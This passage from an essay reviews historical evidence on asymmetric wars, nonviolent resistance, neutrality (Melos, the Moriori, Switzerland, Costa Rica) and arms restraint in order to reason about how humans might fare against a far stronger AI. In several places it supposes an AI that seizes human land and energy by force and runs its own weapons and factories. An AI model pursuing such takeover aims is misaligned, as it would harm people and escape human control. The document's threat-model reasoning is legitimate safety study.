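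Arreguín-Toft's coding also favours his conclusions. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, whereas Briffa left wars without a clear outcome out of his test of attrition. Bombing that targets civilians always counts as barbarism, but bombing that kills them as a side effect counts only if the attacker continued after damage assessments had cast serious doubt on the campaign. Some campaigns are therefore placed in the category predicted to fail partly because they were already failing. Some wars also included several strategies, and when these changed over time, he used only the last pair.

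Weak sides also choose whether and how to fight. Those with mountains to hide in and a friendly population are more likely to become guerrillas, and those with no chance often submit without a war, so they never enter the data. A 51% win rate among the weak parties that fought is therefore not the chance that a randomly chosen weak party would win.

### What the strong side needs from the weak

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan looks instead at what the strong side is trying to achieve. It can seize territory or overthrow a government by force alone, but changing how people behave requires their compliance. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Patricia L. Sullivan*, her 2008 study of military interventions by major powers found that interventions whose aims could be achieved by brute force lasted 15 months on average and succeeded 75% of the time. Those that depended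 on compliance lasted 36 months, and fewer than half achieved their main political aim.

This fits Mack's cases, because an occupier that wants taxes and obedience has to keep paying for soldiers until people give in. An AI that wanted humans' land and energy but not their work would have a brute-force aim.

Nonviolent resistance relies on the same dependence, because rulers need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Among campaigns that faced a crackdown, nonviolent ones were six times as likely to succeed as violent ones.

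Critics who replicated the study report that it misstated some results and that its estimates change a lot with small changes to the statistical model. Researchers may also have missed nonviolent campaigns that failed before anyone outside the country noticed. Missing failures alone probably can't explain the gap in the raw success rates. Bringing the nonviolent rate down from 53% to 26% would take about 104 unrecorded failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns in the data, even if researchers missed no failed violent campaigns.

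Movements may choose nonviolence where they already have good prospects, and this is harder to rule out. A movement with a million supporters in the capital can fill the streets, while a small persecuted group in the hills may see no alternative to fighting. In *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021) respond to one critic of the dataset by pointing to several other factors that such comparisons neglect. Nonviolence's advantage may also be shrinking. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which covers 389 campaigns from 1945 to 2013, reports that nonviolent resistance has succeeded less often since 2001.

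Even if the original figures were right, they would apply only to rulers who depend on people. Soldiers who refuse to shoot at a crowd can bring down a government, but an AI that ran its own weapons and factories would have no soldiers to win over.

### When the strong side is not half-hearted

The side that lost in Vietnam wanted victory only partly, as expected if the pessimistic claim about partial motivation is right. These wars show that a much stronger side can lose because it also wants other things. People sometimes cite Vietnam as a reason for weaker parties to be hopeful, and these wars would be encouraging for humans if the AI were the half-hearted side. But the feared case is a single opponent that is both far more capable and far more determined.

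Weak sides also suffered terrible losses in the wars they won. Vietnam's government estimated in 1995 that the war with the United States had killed about 1.1 million communist fighters and 2 million civilians. The United States lost about 58,000 soldiers. A side that cares about its people may not want to win if so many of them would die.

Arreguín-Toft points out that guerrilla warfare depends on some restraint by the stronger side, because guerrillas leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach. After Britain captured the first Boer capital in March 1900, the remaining Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to keep fighting, and decided to continue partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. Britain moved Boer civilians into camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than all the combatants killed on both sides. Britain, which had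 not intended these deaths, won the war.

Russia's war against the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, from 1830 to 1859, is another example. Fighters in Chechnya would attack Russian columns and disappear into the beech forests, so the Russians cut the forests down. Their heavy artillery could then reach the mountain forts, and resistance soon collapsed.

Brutality doesn't always help the stronger side. German bombing strengthened British resolve in the Second World War, and American bombing of North Vietnam didn't stop it from supporting the guerrillas in the south. Brutality works best when it destroys the resources guerrillas live on. In Algeria, France's brutality worked against it because French voters objected. An opponent with no public to answer to and no other aims wouldn't have that reason to hold back.

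### Melos and the Chatham Islands

Unlike guerrillas, some weak parties have tried not to compete at all. In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent a fleet to the small island of Melos and demanded that it join the Athenian empire and pay tribute. Melos was a Spartan colony that had tried to stay neutral, although it had resisted earlier Athenian attacks. Its leaders offered to be friends with Athens and allies of neither side.

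The Athenian historian Thucydides recounts the talks, though he probably composed much of the dialogue himself. In his account, the Athenians say that friendship with a neutral Melos would harm them more than its hostility, because the people of the many other islands they ruled would take the independence of Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness. Athens therefore couldn't allow Melos to stay neutral, and cared more about the island's effect on others than about its land.

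The Melians hoped for help from Sparta and refused to submit. Athens besieged the city until it surrendered, killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists on the island. Under the Athenian terms, the Melians would have paid tribute and lost their independence but kept their land. They had warned that attacking them would turn other neutrals against Athens. Athens lost the war 12 years later, and the Spartans then brought the surviving Melians home.

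The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, went further than neutrality and renounced killing. By tradition, an ancestor called Nunuku had forbidden it, and men settled quarrels with duels that stopped at first blood. The custom had kept the peace for centuries among people who had no outside enemies. In late 1835, a European ship brought about 900 Māori from two tribes, armed with guns, clubs and axes. Wars in New Zealand had driven them from their homes, and they wanted land where their enemies couldn't reach them.

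The Moriori numbered about 1,700, including children, so they probably had at least as many adults as the newcomers. At a council, some younger men argued that Nunuku's law didn't apply to outsiders. The elders insisted that it did, and the council chose to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The Māori killed about 200 to 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. Disease and mistreatment killed most of the survivors, and by 1862 only about 100 were left. In 1870 a colonial court awarded more than 97% of the land to the Māori claimants. Moriori descendants still live on the islands and elsewhere, and reached a settlement with the New Zealand government in 2020.

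Nobody knows whether fighting would have gone better, since the Moriori had no guns and no experience of war. But the case supports two points in Schmookler's parable. The ocean protected the Moriori only until invaders could cross it easily on someone else's ship, and a rule that worked among themselves didn't protect them from people who didn't share it. The conquerors were refugees looking for a safe place to live, not an opponent that wanted only power. Refusing to fight can fail even against a rival with ordinary aims, if it wants what the weaker side has and expects little resistance.

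### Switzerland and Costa Rica

Switzerland has stayed out of foreign wars since 1815, when the European powers formally recognised its neutrality. They did so partly because none of them wanted a rival to control the Alpine passes. Switzerland's earlier neutrality had not prevented France from invading in 1798.

During the Second World War, Switzerland mobilised about 430,000 soldiers out of a population of 4.2 million. After France fell in 1940, its army prepared to abandon much of the lowlands and fight from the mountains. It also mined the railway tunnels that Germany used to reach Italy. Germany would therefore have suffered heavy losses in an invasion, and the invasion might have destroyed the tunnels it most wanted. This fits the earlier model, in which the defender makes conquest not worth attempting.

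Refusing to fight kept Switzerland safe in the Second World War, but the country was still involved in other ways. The German army drew up invasion plans in 1940 but never used them. Historians disagree about how much Swiss defences had to do with this, because Germany was already getting much of what it wanted. Swiss firms sold it arms and machine tools, Swiss railways carried its freight, and the Swiss National Bank bought its gold, some of it looted. Switzerland also turned away thousands of refugees, many of them Jews.

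Switzerland looks like weaker evidence that armed neutrality works when compared with other neutral countries. Germany invaded neutral Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium in 1940. Belgium had mobilised around 600,000 men, more than Switzerland, but surrendered after 18 days. It lay on the best route into France, which gave Germany a strong reason to invade, and its flat land was easier to cross than Switzerland.

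José Figueres abolished Costa Rica's army in 1948 after winning a civil war, partly to remove a force that could overthrow the government. The constitution of 1949 banned a permanent army. The country has not had a successful coup since.

Costa Rica has had hostile neighbours. Exiled opponents of Figueres invaded from Nicaragua in December 1948 and again in 1955, with the support of Nicaragua's ruler, Anastasio Somoza. Both times the Organization of American States intervened, and in 1955 the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. When Nicaraguan troops occupied a disputed stretch of wetland in 2010, Costa Rica took the matter to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in its favour in 2015.

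Costa Rica therefore relied on an outside enforcer that was much stronger than the likely attacker and had its own reasons to prevent a war. Melos hoped for the same from Sparta but didn't get it. If the attacker had been the strongest power in the region, Costa Rica would have had no stronger state to turn to. These cases are famous, not a representative sample, so they can't show how often refusal succeeds.

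### The renunciation of biological weapons

States can also show restraint by giving up one kind of weapon while keeping others. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit itself to defensive research. The United States didn't wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The treaty had no system of inspections.

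The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials learned much of the truth only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

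Soviet leaders may have acted from fear, ambition or both. Scientists had told them that genetic engineering would make much better weapons possible, which gave them a reason to expand their own programme regardless of what the Americans did. Some Soviet officials also believed that the American programme had continued in secret. According to the former US diplomat Raymond Garthoff, American intelligence had encouraged that belief by feeding false information through double agents. The United States may therefore have undermined its own gesture of restraint, which couldn't reassure a rival that thought it was a trick.

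The United States lost little by renouncing biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union cheated. American planners thought the weapons were unreliable in battle, and nuclear weapons could already deter a Soviet attack. Renouncing biological weapons also made it easier to discourage poorer countries from developing a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. More than 180 states have now joined the Biological Weapons Convention. But a weaker party can learn only a limited amount from this case, because the United States hardly needed the weapons it gave up and kept the means to retaliate.

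Restraint has sometimes brought a quick response in kind. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The exchange resembled Osgood's procedure of small unilateral steps, although neither side could check everything the other did. The Soviet Union was close to collapse and its leaders feared losing control of their short-range weapons, so both sides had reason to withdraw such weapons anyway.

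### Whether arms races lead to war

If arming makes war more likely, restraint could make a weaker side safer even when its rival doesn't respond. Michael Wallace reported strong evidence of a link between arms races and war in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Disputes during an arms race nearly always led to war, and other disputes hardly ever did.

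Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of enemies separately. The two world wars therefore appeared many times, although the pairs were part of the same conflicts. Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with fewer such duplicates and a simpler definition of an arms race, which required both sides to have raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years. Most of the link disappeared:

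| Study | Disputes with an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Diehl's data include so few arms races that a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four if arms races had no effect. Most of the wars he counted began without an arms race.

Later studies have found a link again, though a weaker one than Wallace's. Susan Sample found that military build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to escalate before 1945 but not afterwards, perhaps because nuclear weapons made leaders more cautious. Earlier studies had looked only at countries already in a dispute, so they left out arms races that had kept the peace. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison, identified arms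 races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed, and found that rivals were more likely to have disputes and wars during an arms race.

That still doesn't show which causes which. Arms may frighten a rival into war, as in the security dilemma, but countries also arm because they expect a war. Suppose arming has no effect on the risk of war, and that 40 of 100 hostile pairs of countries will go to war, compared with 5 of 100 calm pairs. If 80% of the hostile pairs and 10% of the calm ones have an arms race, 36% of the pairs with an arms race will go to war, compared with 11% of the others, so arming would appear to triple the risk.

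Studying only rivals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some rivalries are more dangerous than others. The studies also mostly measure what happens when both sides arm, but a weaker side deciding whether to hold back alone needs to know what happens when only its rival arms. In addition, most of these data would count a country that gives in without a dispute as a case of peace, if it appeared at all.
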